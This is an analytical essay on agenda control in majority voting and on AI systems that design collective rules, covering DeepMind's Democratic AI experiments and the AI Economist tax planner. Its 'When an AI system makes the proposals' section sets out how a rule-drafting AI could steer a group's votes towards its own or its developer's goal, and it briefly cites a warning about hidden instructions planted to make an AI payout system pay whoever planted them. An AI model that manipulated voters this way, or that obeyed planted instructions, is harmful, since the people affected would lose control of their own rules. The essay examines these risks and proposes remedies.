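The theorem establishes that a chain of votes exists, but Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the proposer can use it only under further conditions. She must know everyone's preferences. Voters must be willing to switch for a tiny gain and must vote on each proposal as it comes, without looking ahead or making deals. The proposer must also be free to choose the order of the votes and to make as many proposals as she likes, however different they are.

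Feld and colleagues study how long the chain of votes has to be. They use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. When the yolk is small, the voters nearly have a common centre. A proposer can then easily move the outcome towards that centre, but moving it outward takes a long series of votes on proposals that swing back and forth across the map, and most groups would lose patience.

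Foresight seems to be an even better defence. Group 1 would have turned down its sixth coin in the first vote if it had seen the second one coming. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* shows that foresight can fail if the proposer chooses each proposal after seeing the last result. In its main example, Rule 4 is in force, only the manager can propose, and there will be three votes. Everyone knows these rankings:

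| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
| Member A | Rule 4 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Member B | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 1 |
| Member C | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |

All three members prefer Rule 4 to Rule 1. But two of them prefer Rule 3 to Rule 4, two prefer Rule 2 to Rule 3, and two prefer Rule 1 to Rule 2.

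It is easiest to work backwards from the last vote, when the manager will propose whichever rule is best for her among those that can win. That is Rule 3 if Rule 4 is still in force, Rule 2 if Rule 3 is in force, and Rule 1 if Rule 2 is in force.

Suppose Rule 4 is still in force at the second vote and the manager proposes Rule 3. If the members refuse, they will get Rule 3 anyway in the last vote. If they accept, they will end up with Rule 2. Members A and B prefer Rule 2 to Rule 3, so they accept. By the same reasoning, if Rule 3 is already in force at the second vote, the members will end up with Rule 1.

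In the first vote, the manager proposes Rule 3. Accepting it leads to Rule 1, and rejecting it leads to Rule 2. Members A and C prefer Rule 1 to Rule 2, so they accept, and the manager gets her favourite. Nobody has made a mistake, but all three members would rather have kept the rule they started with. They could have kept it only by binding themselves to reject Rule 3 in the last vote, but by then Members B and C would want to accept it.

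If the manager had to announce all her proposals in advance, she could get no further than Rule 2. Her power also depends on a known last vote. The paper cites models in which the group can always reconsider and the proposer is much weaker. A developer who insists on a deadline for adopting a rule may therefore gain from the deadline itself.

The same paper shows why proposers like to bundle issues. On a single scale, repeated votes would get the manager no further than the first one, because no proposal above 70 can beat 70. If she can attach payments to her proposals, repeated votes can get her everything she wants. Requiring a larger majority only slows her down. When there is money to divide, she needs three rounds of voting if the required majority is two-thirds or less, and about ten if it is nine-tenths. This holds unless some member has a veto.

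Groups in laboratories behave much less erratically. In a 1978 experiment by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, five-person committees chose points on a two-dimensional map, and members earned more the closer the result was to their assigned favourite. The results clustered near the middle, and it made little difference whether an unbeaten point existed. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments with groups of 5 and 35, in which the outcomes overwhelmingly lay in or near the uncovered set. An option is outside this set if some alternative beats both that option and everything that option beats.

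These experiments are good evidence against the idea that majority voting can lead to any outcome. But any member of Fiorina and Plott's committees could make a proposal, so the results reveal little about what happens when one person has a monopoly on proposals. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though it leaves open how wide that range of circumstances is. But Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller found in 1984 that people with a monopoly on proposals took less than they could have according to the theory.

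A person who gets to divide the coins often leaves some for the others, and a concern for fairness is one plausible reason. That would matter here because a system that searches for the highest score will leave some only if doing so raises the score or the developer has ruled out leaving none.

### When an AI system makes the proposals

The case for worrying about a rule-designing system's agenda power rests on four premises:

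1. The system drafts every option that reaches the ballot.
2. It can predict how people will vote.
3. It serves a goal, its own or its developer's, that differs from what the voters want.
4. Nobody else can add or amend an option.

If all four are true, the system can do what the manager did, and every vote it wins will be genuine.

AI systems already write drafts for groups. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people took part in three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with AI agents, letting an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Letting an agent speak for them closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion. But an AI "Policy Writer" drafted the result in all three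 versions, so participants were comparing ways of giving input to the drafter and had no option to write the draft themselves.

People may also raise few objections to what the drafter writes. In an earlier stage of the study, agents representing simulated people wrote policy statements in ordinary prose. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. They disagreed when they had to divide a fixed budget. Simulated people may be easier to please than real ones, but both probably overlook conflicts when the wording is agreeable.

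Language model training has a similar feature. Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose the alternatives before any voting method can be used. In practice, people usually compare a handful of responses, often produced by the model itself, so they can't reward an answer it never gives.

Predicting votes is harder, but the proposer doesn't need perfect predictions. Suppose the manager knows only that the median member's favourite lies somewhere between 35 and 45. With a status quo of 10, any proposal below 60 is certain to win, so her uncertainty lowers the highest proposal she can safely make by about 10 points. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gudiño and colleagues in which language models representing individuals predicted those people's policy choices better than political orientation did. Such predictions might be good enough for one proposal about one number,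 but a long chain of votes on a complicated rule requires accurate predictions for many narrow comparisons, and one error can break the chain.

A computer can search through more chains of votes than a person can, which weakens one practical objection to McKelvey's theorem. But members still have to turn up and vote at every step. Short chains are more dangerous than long ones because members can hold three votes in a single meeting.

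The system's goal can be benign. Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent may sincerely believe that the schools need more money. A system that maximises total coins would likewise push for shares by amount, whatever the members thought of the resulting gap. A draft can also favour one side without anyone intending it. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that people had more influence on the final draft if they told their agents to write at greater length or to be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on one particular model also had more influence.

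The ban on amendments is the easiest of the four for members to change, and without it the other three do much less harm. A system may still draft 69, predict the vote correctly and aim for a large reserve, but its proposal will lose once a member proposes 40.

### Remedies

The simplest precaution is a final vote between the winning proposal and the original status quo, which leaves all four premises in place but limits the damage. Feld and colleagues note that parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally requires such a vote, and that it confines the proposer to options that beat the original. The division that left Groups 1 and 2 with 0 and 1 coins would fail two to one, and Rule 1 would lose to Rule 4 unanimously. The manager could still get her 69, because 69 beats 10 in a direct vote.

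Members have to compare the current rule with the original one. A developer might update a learned rule every month, and each version might beat the one before it while the members gradually end up with a rule they would never have accepted at the start. Once a year, they could vote between the current rule and the one they had twelve months earlier.

Open amendment removes the fourth premise. It works very well on a single scale, where 40 beats every other figure. When members are dividing a fixed sum, it brings back the cycles and gives an advantage to whoever makes the last amendment. This is still better than giving the developer that advantage permanently. But a procedure can be called open while one person still controls the proposals, and *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* extends its result to a form of "open-rule" bargaining where this is the case.

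A right for citizens to put their own proposals on the ballot also removes the fourth premise, at least formally. Romer and Rosenthal observe that popular initiatives of the Californian kind are expensive to launch, so a few groups may still control the agenda. Proposing an alternative to a learned rule also takes technical skill. A household that thinks newcomers get too little can't rewrite a neural network. For the right to be of much use, members would need to be able to run the system with a different objective and put the result to a vote.

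Voting paragraph by paragraph makes bundling harder. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one dimension at a time as an answer to McKelvey. The cooperative could settle the reserve first and the newcomers' share afterwards, and each vote could have its own median. But somebody must decide how to divide the questions, and the members may still dislike the resulting package.

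If members can also write the paragraphs, the system is no longer the only drafter. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, Finanser and Talmon (2025) model a community, such as the residents of a building, whose members propose paragraphs and vote for or against them at any time. They measure a member's satisfaction as the share of the paragraphs she voted on whose outcome matched her vote. Maximising total satisfaction requires dividing each member's single vote among all the paragraphs she votes on.

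Suppose three conscientious members vote on ten paragraphs each and all oppose one of them. Because each member's vote is split across the paragraphs they vote on, together they count for only 0.3 against it. A fourth member who votes only on that paragraph counts for 1 in favour, so it goes into the document. A system that submits many proposals could therefore dilute the votes of the most careful readers, so the cooperative would need to limit how many it can submit.

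Finanser and Talmon also prove that no rule can both maximise satisfaction and guarantee that the text eventually settles. If the text always follows current opinion, members can reverse it whenever they change their minds. Their compromise is to make the test for including a paragraph stricter over time. In simulations with language models as members, some versions settled quickly on texts with high satisfaction. However, a test that becomes stricter may favour whoever drafts fastest at the beginning, which is likely to be an AI system.

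Having several AI systems compete to propose options would end a single system's monopoly without requiring members to draft the options themselves. In February 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an open competition among AI models, judged by a human jury. The jurors decide a small sample of cases, and the models that agree with them best gain influence over the rest. *Distilled Human Judgment*, by a member of the Ethereum Foundation's staff, compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. The foundation has tried the idea in competitions to allocate funding to software projects and to spot accounts run by bots.

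Buterin worries about relying on one model partly for security reasons. In a post reported by The Daily Hodl (2025), he warned that if a single AI system hands out money, people will plant hidden instructions telling it to pay them. With several models, anyone can check for such instructions, and a jury can mark down a model that follows them.

Rules are harder for jurors to judge than grants. Jurors can tell whether a software project deserves money, but they may not see what a sharing rule does until people have lived under it for a year. Whoever selects the jury's cases also has agenda power.

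The rivals' incentives also matter. If the developers of both systems profit from a large reserve, neither system has a reason to undercut the other, and the members may see proposals of 69 and 68. But if each system gains only when the members choose its proposal, one will offer 60, the other will offer 50, and competition will push them towards 40.

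## Training a system to win votes: the Democratic AI experiments

A developer can also make winning votes the objective of a single system. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this with the four-player investment game and called the method Democratic AI. They described it in a preprint and then in a journal article, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). The two versions differ on a few figures, and one of the main results is probably a little too high in both.

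### The game

The investment game is a version of the public goods game, which economists use to study free riding. Players choose their contributions privately, and the common fund grows by a factor of 1.6 before the group shares it.

One player in each group received 10 coins a round. The other three all received the same amount, which was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Incomes were assigned at random and stayed the same for the whole session.

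A session began with ten practice rounds under equal shares. The group then played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, voted for one of the two, and played four more rounds. According to Koster and colleagues' summary on DeepMind's website, players knew the rules only as the decisions of two "referees", A and B. Players saw what everyone paid in and got back, but had to work out how each referee behaved.

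### Three ways to divide 17.6 coins

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others have 2 each and put in both. The fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. The experiments used three standard rules for dividing it, which are the equal shares, shares by amount and shares by fraction of the earlier examples under more political names:

| Rule | Name in the article | Rich player's payout | Each other player's payout | Coins afterwards |
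|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4, 4.4, 4.4, 4.4 |
| Shares by amount | Libertarian | 8 | 3.2 | 13, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 |
| Shares by fraction | Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 |

When the fund is shared by the fraction each player gave, the rich player counts for 0.5 and each of the others for 1, for a total of 3.5. The rich player gets 0.5/3.5, or one-seventh, of the fund, and each of the others gets two-sevenths. The name "liberal egalitarian" comes from the view in political philosophy that people should answer for their choices but not for the advantages they started with.

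The rich player has put in 5 coins and got 2.5 back, and would also lose coins by contributing any other amount. A rich player who works this out will stop contributing, and the others' payouts will fall from 5.0 to 3.2, the same as under shares by amount. So the poorer players do better under shares by fraction than under shares by amount only while the rich player keeps contributing at a loss.

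In the first experiment, rich players contributed less under shares by fraction when the others were poorer. The preprint reported the same pattern for shares by amount, but that effect is no longer statistically significant in the published article. Koster and colleagues conclude that greater inequality dampened productivity, which is true of their game but not of public goods games in general. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) found in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when the return grows in proportion to contributions. It lowered the total when the return depended on reaching a threshold.

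### From recorded games to a learned rule

The researchers first built simulated players for the system to practise on. They trained neural networks to imitate a single player, using pilot games that roughly 4,000 participants had played under a variety of rules and incomes. Each network takes in what all four players had, gave and received, and predicts how many coins its player will put in next.

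The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their relative payout, meaning their payout divided by their income, so the researchers based the voting formula on it. If two rules give a simulated player the same relative payout over the game, the player is equally likely to vote for either. If the relative payout is higher by 1 under one rule, the player has about an 80 percent chance of voting for that rule. A difference of 1 is 2 extra coins over the whole game for a player who receives 2 coins a round and 10 extra coins for a player who receives 10, so it takes five times as many coins to sway the richer player.

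The system was learning to win votes as this formula defined them, and the formula leaves out the coins a player keeps. A rich player who puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back is worse off than one who puts in nothing, but the formula counts the 2.5 in the rule's favour. Training therefore favoured rules that drew coins in, even from players who would have done better to keep them. The researchers had reason to choose this formula, since relative payout also predicted the votes in the later experiments more consistently than the other measures in their analysis.

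The researchers then trained the system with reinforcement learning. In each round, the system received every player's income, contribution and fraction given, and divided the whole fund into four shares. Each training step ran 512 simulated games under the system's current rule and 512 under a rival rule, counted 2,048 simulated votes, and adjusted the system to win more votes. Training took 10,000 steps, or more than ten million games.

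To find a strong rival, the researchers defined a family of rules with two parameters. One sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution and how much on other people's. The other sets whether contributions count in coins or as fractions of income. All three standard rules belong to this family. The researchers then ran a tournament of head-to-head votes among the simulated players. Shares by fraction beat every other rule, which made it the Condorcet winner within the family, though it got only 50.6 percent against a half-and-half mix of amount and fraction. The tournament produced no cycles.

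Finally, the researchers tested the learned rule on new people, added the new games to their data, and repeated the whole process. The rule in the published results came from several rounds of this.

### What the system learned

The learned rule resembles shares by fraction, except that it pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. If a rich player puts in 3 coins out of 10 while the others give everything, shares by fraction would pay 1.3 coins back. The learned rule would pay close to nothing and give the difference to the others, since it always hands out the whole fund. A half-hearted contribution becomes the worst choice available, which pushes players to give either generously or nothing.

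Koster and colleagues describe the resulting mechanism as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum, because it favours people who start with less and penalises free riders. They report that it balanced the group's total earnings with equal outcomes better than the rival mechanisms did.

Research on other games suggests that it is hard to avoid balancing equality against rewards for contribution. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* reports that, in simulated networks, equal division can weaken the incentive to contribute, while division strictly by contribution can make an early advantage last. Penn Today quotes the biologist Joshua Plotkin, whose theoretical work found that cooperation tends to benefit the better connected, as saying that "equality and cooperation are often in conflict". These results support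 the learned rule's premise that a balance is needed, but they don't show that cutting off low contributors is the right way to achieve it.

The rule has no memory, so it can't penalize a player for what happened in earlier rounds, and it treats all four players alike. The preprint describes it as about as simple as the standard rules, while the published article describes it as more complex but still possible to put into words.

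### The votes

The second experiment asked new players to compare the learned rule with each standard rule. These are the shares of votes that the learned rule won, worked out from the counts in the preprint's supplement:

| Coins per round (rich player, then each of the others) | Against equal shares | Against shares by amount | Against shares by fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
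| 10 and 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 10 and 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 10 and 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10 and 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |
| All groups | 66% | 61% | 54% |

The wins over equal shares and shares by amount are convincing because they hold at every level of inequality, and most of the margins are wide.

The vote was much closer against shares by fraction. Both versions of the study give the overall result as 951 votes out of 1,744, or 54.5 percent, but the counts for the five kinds of group add up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8 percent. The larger denominator is almost certainly right, because Koster and colleagues report 4,776 participants across their first three experiments, and the separate groups add up to that total only if 1,768 people took part in this comparison.

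The correction is small, and it matters less than the difference between groups with equal and unequal incomes. Among groups with unequal incomes, the learned rule won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9 percent, which is practically a tie. Of its overall lead of 134 votes, 108 came from groups in which all four players received 10 coins.

In those groups, shares by fraction and shares by amount are the same rule, because 5 coins is half of everybody's income. That rule already makes it worthwhile to contribute everything. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that the learned rule improved on it by paying extra for generous contributions, presumably so that players who didn't know the rule would find out sooner that giving pays. If they are right, a developer might get much of the same benefit by explaining the simple rule to players in one sentence.

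Where inequality was greatest, the learned rule lost by 162 votes to 210. The article combines this case with the next most unequal one, where the learned rule's overall share was 47.4 percent, and reports no reliable difference between the rules. However, its statistical test was one-sided and could detect only whether the learned rule did better than its rival. If all 372 votes in the most unequal groups were independent, a gap of that size in either direction would occur by chance about once in 70 tries. The evidence is weaker than that because four people who have just played together tend to vote alike. The most unequal groups may still have slightly preferred the simple rule, although simulations of the voters had predicted a narrow win for the learned one.

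This may be partly because a player with 2 coins can give only none, half or all of them, so a complex rule has little variation to respond to. But people have the most reason to argue about redistribution in a group with one rich member and three poor ones, and for those groups ten million simulated games produced no rule that real players reliably preferred to one simple enough to apply with a pocket calculator.

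### Training on rational players

The researchers also tested whether human data was necessary. They trained a second system in the same way, but with simulated players who knew the rule exactly and adjusted their contributions to increase their own earnings.

When incomes were unequal, this second system learned to pay the three poorer players and neglect the rich one. Although this favored three of the four voters, it failed with real people because the rich player quickly stopped contributing and the fund shrank for everyone. In the third experiment, 421 of 736 players, or 57.2 percent, preferred the rule from the system trained on human play. When all four players had equal incomes, the two rules did about equally well.

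Both kinds of simulated player voted by the same formula, so the experiment compares two models of how people contribute but doesn't compare models of how they vote. It is still good evidence that a designer who assumes everyone calculates perfectly will misjudge a group with unequal incomes.

It also shows one way this game differs from dividing a fixed sum. The rich player can refuse to pay in, so exploiting that player costs the others money. This protects a minority only if the majority needs something from it, and many outvoted groups have nothing to withhold.

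### Human referees

To test whether a person could do the job, the researchers recruited 61 people who had already played the game and trained them as referees for up to an hour. Each referee divided the fund in three practice games with simulated players and learned after each game how many votes they had won. They then did the same for real groups and earned £2 for every vote. Each of these groups had one player with 10 coins and three with 4.

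The real players played under both a human referee and the learned rule without knowing which was which. To stop them from favouring the system for its speed, the researchers made it wait as long as people had taken in earlier trials. It ended up slower than the human referees, averaging 40 seconds a round to their 33.

The learned rule won 62.4 percent of the votes in the published article and 63.3 percent in the preprint. It won 62.2 percent in groups that nobody dropped out of. The referees were less likely than the system to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave too little to poorer players who had put in most of what they had. They made these mistakes even though they could remember earlier rounds, while the system had no memory of them.

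Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong baseline, because people have a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment. That seems generous, since the referees had three practice games and the learned rule had ten million. In groups with the same incomes, shares by fraction won 48 percent of the votes against the learned rule, compared with about 38 percent for the human referees. Different people took part in the two comparisons, but the referees would probably have done better by applying this simple rule than by using their own judgement. The experiment is a fair test of the learned rule against beginners, but it doesn't show how the rule would do against an experienced economist or a rule that the players had negotiated among themselves.

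### Letting the players divide the fund

These experiments did not compare the AI's rule with letting the group decide for itself how to share the fund. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) let players vote on this in every round. Their 76 groups had five members each and played for 25 rounds. Each player received 10 units of money a round, and contributions to the fund were doubled. Under equal shares, each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to the contributor, the same as in DeepMind's game.

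Players could vote to pay the fund to those who had contributed at least the group's average, to those who had contributed no more than the average, or to everybody equally. They could also abstain. In three versions of the game a vote cost 0, 1 or 3 units, and a fourth version used equal shares with no vote:

| Version | Average contribution (out of 10) | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no vote | 3.88 | |
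| Free vote | 6.99 | 2.4% |
| Vote costs 1 unit | 6.44 | 26.7% |
| Vote costs 3 units | 5.12 | 40.0% |

When players could vote freely, contributions were 80 percent higher than under equal shares and kept rising as the game went on. Without help from an AI system, players mostly voted to reward those who contributed.

When voting cost something, players began to leave it to others. At a cost of 3 units, players who abstained got an average of 1.84 units more from the fund than those who voted in the same round, after subtracting the cost of voting. When voting was free, abstainers got 3.48 units less than voters. Salahshour and colleagues call the result democratic free riding. Fewer people voted, but those who still paid to vote didn't turn against contributors.

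All the players in this study had the same income, which is the easy case because shares by amount would also solve the problem. The study therefore doesn't show that a group of one rich and three poor players could find a division as popular as the learned rule. It does suggest that equal shares are a weak baseline, because players who could vote on the division found a better one within 25 rounds.

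The findings on cost, by contrast, favor a learned rule. The cooperative's 300 households are unlikely to turn up every month to vote on a division, and a learned rule keeps working when they stay at home. Any standing rule has this advantage, whoever designs it, but households that never turn up may also fail to notice when the rule goes wrong.

### A ballot drawn from a hat

After each group in the DeepMind experiments voted, the software chose between the two rules at random rather than by majority, giving each rule a chance equal to its share of the four votes. If three players voted for A and one for B, A had a 75 percent chance of governing the last four rounds.

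This is a sensible design for an experiment because four voters can easily tie, and a lottery settles ties without an extra rule. Each vote also raises the chance of the rule it supports by 25 percentage points whatever the others do, so every player has a reason to think about the choice and vote honestly. With only two options, a simple majority vote would also have given players no reason to misreport their preference, but a player who expected the other three to agree would have had little reason to think carefully.

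It also means that the "majority" in the results is a majority of all votes pooled across groups. A rule can win that majority and still lose in most groups. Suppose 100 groups of four players vote. In 40 groups all four players choose the learned rule, and in the other 60 it loses by three votes to one. It wins 220 of the 400 votes, or 55 percent, but under majority rule 60 of the 100 groups would have rejected it. When support is close to half, as it was against shares by fraction, the share of votes is therefore a poor guide to how many groups would have adopted the rule. Koster and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can count how many would have.

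The system's objective was likewise the number of votes, not the number of groups won. Three votes make a majority in a group of four, so a system trained to win groups would gain nothing from the fourth player's vote once it was sure of the other three. A system trained to win votes would still gain from it. This protects the rich player more than majority rule would, but only slightly, since the system trained on rational players had the same objective and still neglected the rich player.

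### From a short game to a real institution

The players came from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two crowdsourcing sites where people in Britain and the United States do small tasks for pay. They earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. They aren't a representative sample of any public. A developer could fix this by recruiting a better sample, but the simplicity of the game is harder to fix.

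Nobody in the game had earned their income, and people may be more willing to redistribute money that came from luck than money someone saved. The players also had no needs to pay for. In the cooperative, a household that invests little one year might be free riding, or it might be paying for a funeral. The learned rule uses only income and contributions, so it would give the household almost nothing in either case. A household that dislikes this might have to live with it for years, rather than the four rounds a player faces, and might vote differently with that in mind.

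The players also voted from experience, without having either rule explained to them. A person who has lived under a rule for ten rounds may know more about its effects than one who has read a description. But members of an institution usually ratify a rule after reading the proposal and before living under it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently to a rule once somebody had explained it, and that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known which one was human.

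After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees. By far the strongest predictor of a player's vote was which referee they expected to do better under personally. Views about fairness and cooperation also mattered, but much less. The reported preference for the learned rule therefore mostly means that players expected to earn more under it. That is a good reason to vote for a rule, but it makes the result less informative about what people think is just.

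Players considered the learned rule more transparent and predictable than equal shares, even though equal shares is much simpler. Perhaps they were judging how well they could predict their own payout. Under equal shares, most of a player's payout depends on what the other three players contribute, while the learned rule ties it much more closely to the player's own contribution. If so, when members call a rule "transparent" in a survey, their answers may reflect how steady their payments are more than whether they understand the rule.

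### What the researchers decided

Koster and colleagues argue that training on votes spares AI researchers from having to choose an objective for each problem. This is partly true. A developer who trains a system on a measure of welfare has to decide how much production to give up for equality, and here the researchers left that trade-off to the votes. But they still chose whom to recruit, how many players would be rich, the formula that turned payouts into simulated votes, and the alternatives that the system competed against.

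None of the standard rules in the tests cuts off people who give less than half of what they have. Someone who has read the results could write a one-sentence rule that divides the money in proportion to the fraction each person gives and pays nothing to anyone who gives less than 50 percent. If that rule did as well as the learned rule in a vote, the cooperative could adopt it and not use the neural network. The experiments don't include that comparison, so their results can't separate the value of the network from the value of the idea it produced. A follow-up project trained without rivals chosen by researchers, but someone still has to choose which rules the learned rule must beat in a final test.

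In the supplement to the preprint, Koster and colleagues present the choice of rivals as a safeguard, since "humans retain control in part by specifying the competitors". This is a form of human control, but it belongs to the researchers, who hold the same agenda power as the cooperative's manager.

This is why the name "Democratic AI" annoyed some political theorists. Saetra et al. object that it reduces democracy to majority voting and leaves out political leadership and the organisations through which people press their interests. In the game, the three poorer players couldn't form a party, propose their own rule or make a deal with the rich player. The critics also worry about who gains if such methods spread, and suggest that "oligarchic" would be a better word for a system run by the companies with the data, computing power and expertise. Their complaint about the name is fair, but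 it doesn't change the finding that most players preferred the learned rule to equal shares and to shares based on the amount contributed.

Koster and colleagues write that their results don't imply support for "AI government", meaning autonomous systems that make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to develop policies and would let elected human representatives decide whether to put them into force. But by the time a representative sees the learned rule, the developer has already chosen the sample, the voting formula and the rival rules. A representative who disagrees with those choices can reject the rule, but would have to persuade the developer to train the system again to get a better one.

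## When the system's objective is not the public's

A system that learns from votes includes people's preferences in its objective, however roughly. Other rule-designing systems maximise a formula that researchers wrote. The people who would live under the rules had no say in that formula, and it can differ from what they want in several ways.

The developer may openly choose a goal that people don't share. A charity might train a system to minimise inequality for a cooperative whose members mostly want growth, or a government might use one to find regulations to cut when most voters want to keep them. This kind of mismatch is easy to detect, because the developer can publish the objective and ask people whether they agree with it.

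The developer may also want what the members want, but measure something else. Suppose it wants them to be content and measures contentment by how much they pay into the fund. Under the rules tried so far, contented members paid in more, so the measure looks sound. A search through thousands of rules then selects whichever brings in the most money. Some rules do this by pleasing the members and others by making it ruinous to hold anything back, and both kinds can get the same score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. To detect the problem, the cooperative would have to measure contentment separately, perhaps with a yearly survey,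 and watch for a score that keeps rising while the survey answers get worse.

The developer may instead build the system to serve its own interest. Suppose it charges 1 percent of everything the members pay into the fund. In the four-player investment game, self-interested players pay in 16 coins under shares by amount, 6 under shares by fraction and none under equal shares. The three rules rank in the same order by the players' total earnings, so a system that maximises fees would pick the same rule as one that maximises the players' earnings. The members therefore can't tell from the rule which objective the developer used. To find out, they need a case where the two objectives favour different rules, such as a year in which the fund is going to lose money. Members would do best to keep their coins that year, so a rule that still encouraged them to pay in would serve the developer.

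### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce and Harvard trained a system to set income taxes in a simulated economy. A revised version appeared as a journal article in 2022.

The economy is a small video game in which four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Each house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a neural network called the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5 percentage points. At the end of the year, the workers share the tax revenue equally. The planner receives data on what each worker owns and earns, but not on how skilled they are.

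Training takes place on two levels. Each worker learns by trial and error to get as many coins as possible for as little effort as possible, with each extra coin worth less than the one before. Above the workers, the planner adjusts the tax rates to raise its own objective. Training is unstable because both learn at the same time. A worker who has learned how hard to work under a 20 percent tax has to learn again at 70 percent, and by then the planner's rates are suited to the workers' old behavior.

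High taxes early in training are especially harmful because an unskilled worker who pays them may learn that doing nothing is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced first the penalty for effort and then the taxes, and exposed the workers to many random tax rates before the planner began to learn in earnest.

The workers with little building skill became gatherers and sold their materials to the best builders. High earners learned to alternate high-income years with low-income ones, so that more of their income was taxed at low rates.

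### Equality multiplied by productivity

The planner's main objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient and runs from 0, when one person has all the coins, to 1, when everyone has the same number. For four people, it is 1 minus four-thirds of the Gini coefficient.

Surprisingly, this seemingly even-handed compromise gives the same product under shares by amount and shares by fraction in the investment game. Under shares by amount, the players end with 16, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2 coins. The total is 25.6 and equality is 0.5, so their product is 12.8. Under shares by fraction, the rich player has 10 coins and the others still have 3.2 each. The total falls to 19.6 and equality rises to about 0.65, so the product is again 12.8.

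The tie is no accident. For any four people, the product equals:

2 × the poorest person's coins + 4/3 × the second poorest's + 2/3 × the third poorest's + 0 × the richest's

An extra coin for the richest person raises the total but lowers equality, and the two effects cancel exactly. In a group of any size, the weight on each person's coins falls in equal steps from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. The richest person's coins therefore count toward the planner's objective only as a source of tax revenue and of business for the others. Many people would defend that position, but few would guess it from the phrase "equality multiplied by productivity".

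The product also leaves out effort, although the simulated workers care about both how many coins they earn and how hard they work for them. A tax schedule that made everybody work twice as long for slightly more money would raise the planner's score and could leave every worker worse off. Zheng and colleagues' alternative objective does include effort. They call it utilitarian, but it weights each person by the inverse of their income, so somebody with 5 coins counts four times as much as somebody with 20.

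### The taxes it learned

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's tax rates with no taxes, with the 2018 US federal schedule, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a very simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula, which is a good sign that the training works.

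In the building game, the planner did better than Saez's formula. The product of equality and productivity was 16 percent higher in the 2020 version and at least 12 percent higher in the main four-worker test of 2022. This is partly because the formula treats each person's response to tax as independent of everyone else's. In the game, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the earnings of the two least skilled workers, who never earned enough to pay it, because the best builder bought less wood and stone and the price fell.

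The planner's tax rates look odd. In the main four-worker economy, Zheng and colleagues report the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on incomes just below that range and from 160 to 510. Since one coin stands for $1,000, somebody earning $50,000 would lose more of their next dollar to tax than somebody earning $300,000. In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues instead describe rates above 50 percent at every level of income and up to 80 percent on lower incomes, which they think "unlikely to be politically palatable". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but they may refer to different schedules, because the planner learned different ones for different maps and objectives.

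A high tax rate on low earners can still leave them better off, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Suppose four people earn 10, 20, 40 and 200 coins, and pay 80 percent on the first 40 coins and 50 percent on the rest. The tax raises 168 coins, so each person gets 42 back. They end up with 44, 46, 50 and 130. If everyone worked as much as before, the three lowest earners would be better off than with no tax, even though they paid 80 percent on everything they earned. Whether this schedule won a vote might therefore depend on whether people saw their final incomes or only the rates.

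A better reason to distrust such rates is that in a group of four, each person gets back a quarter of their own tax. A rate of 80 percent then discourages work only as much as a rate of 60 percent would in a large country, so a planner that learned from four workers will overestimate how much tax people can bear.

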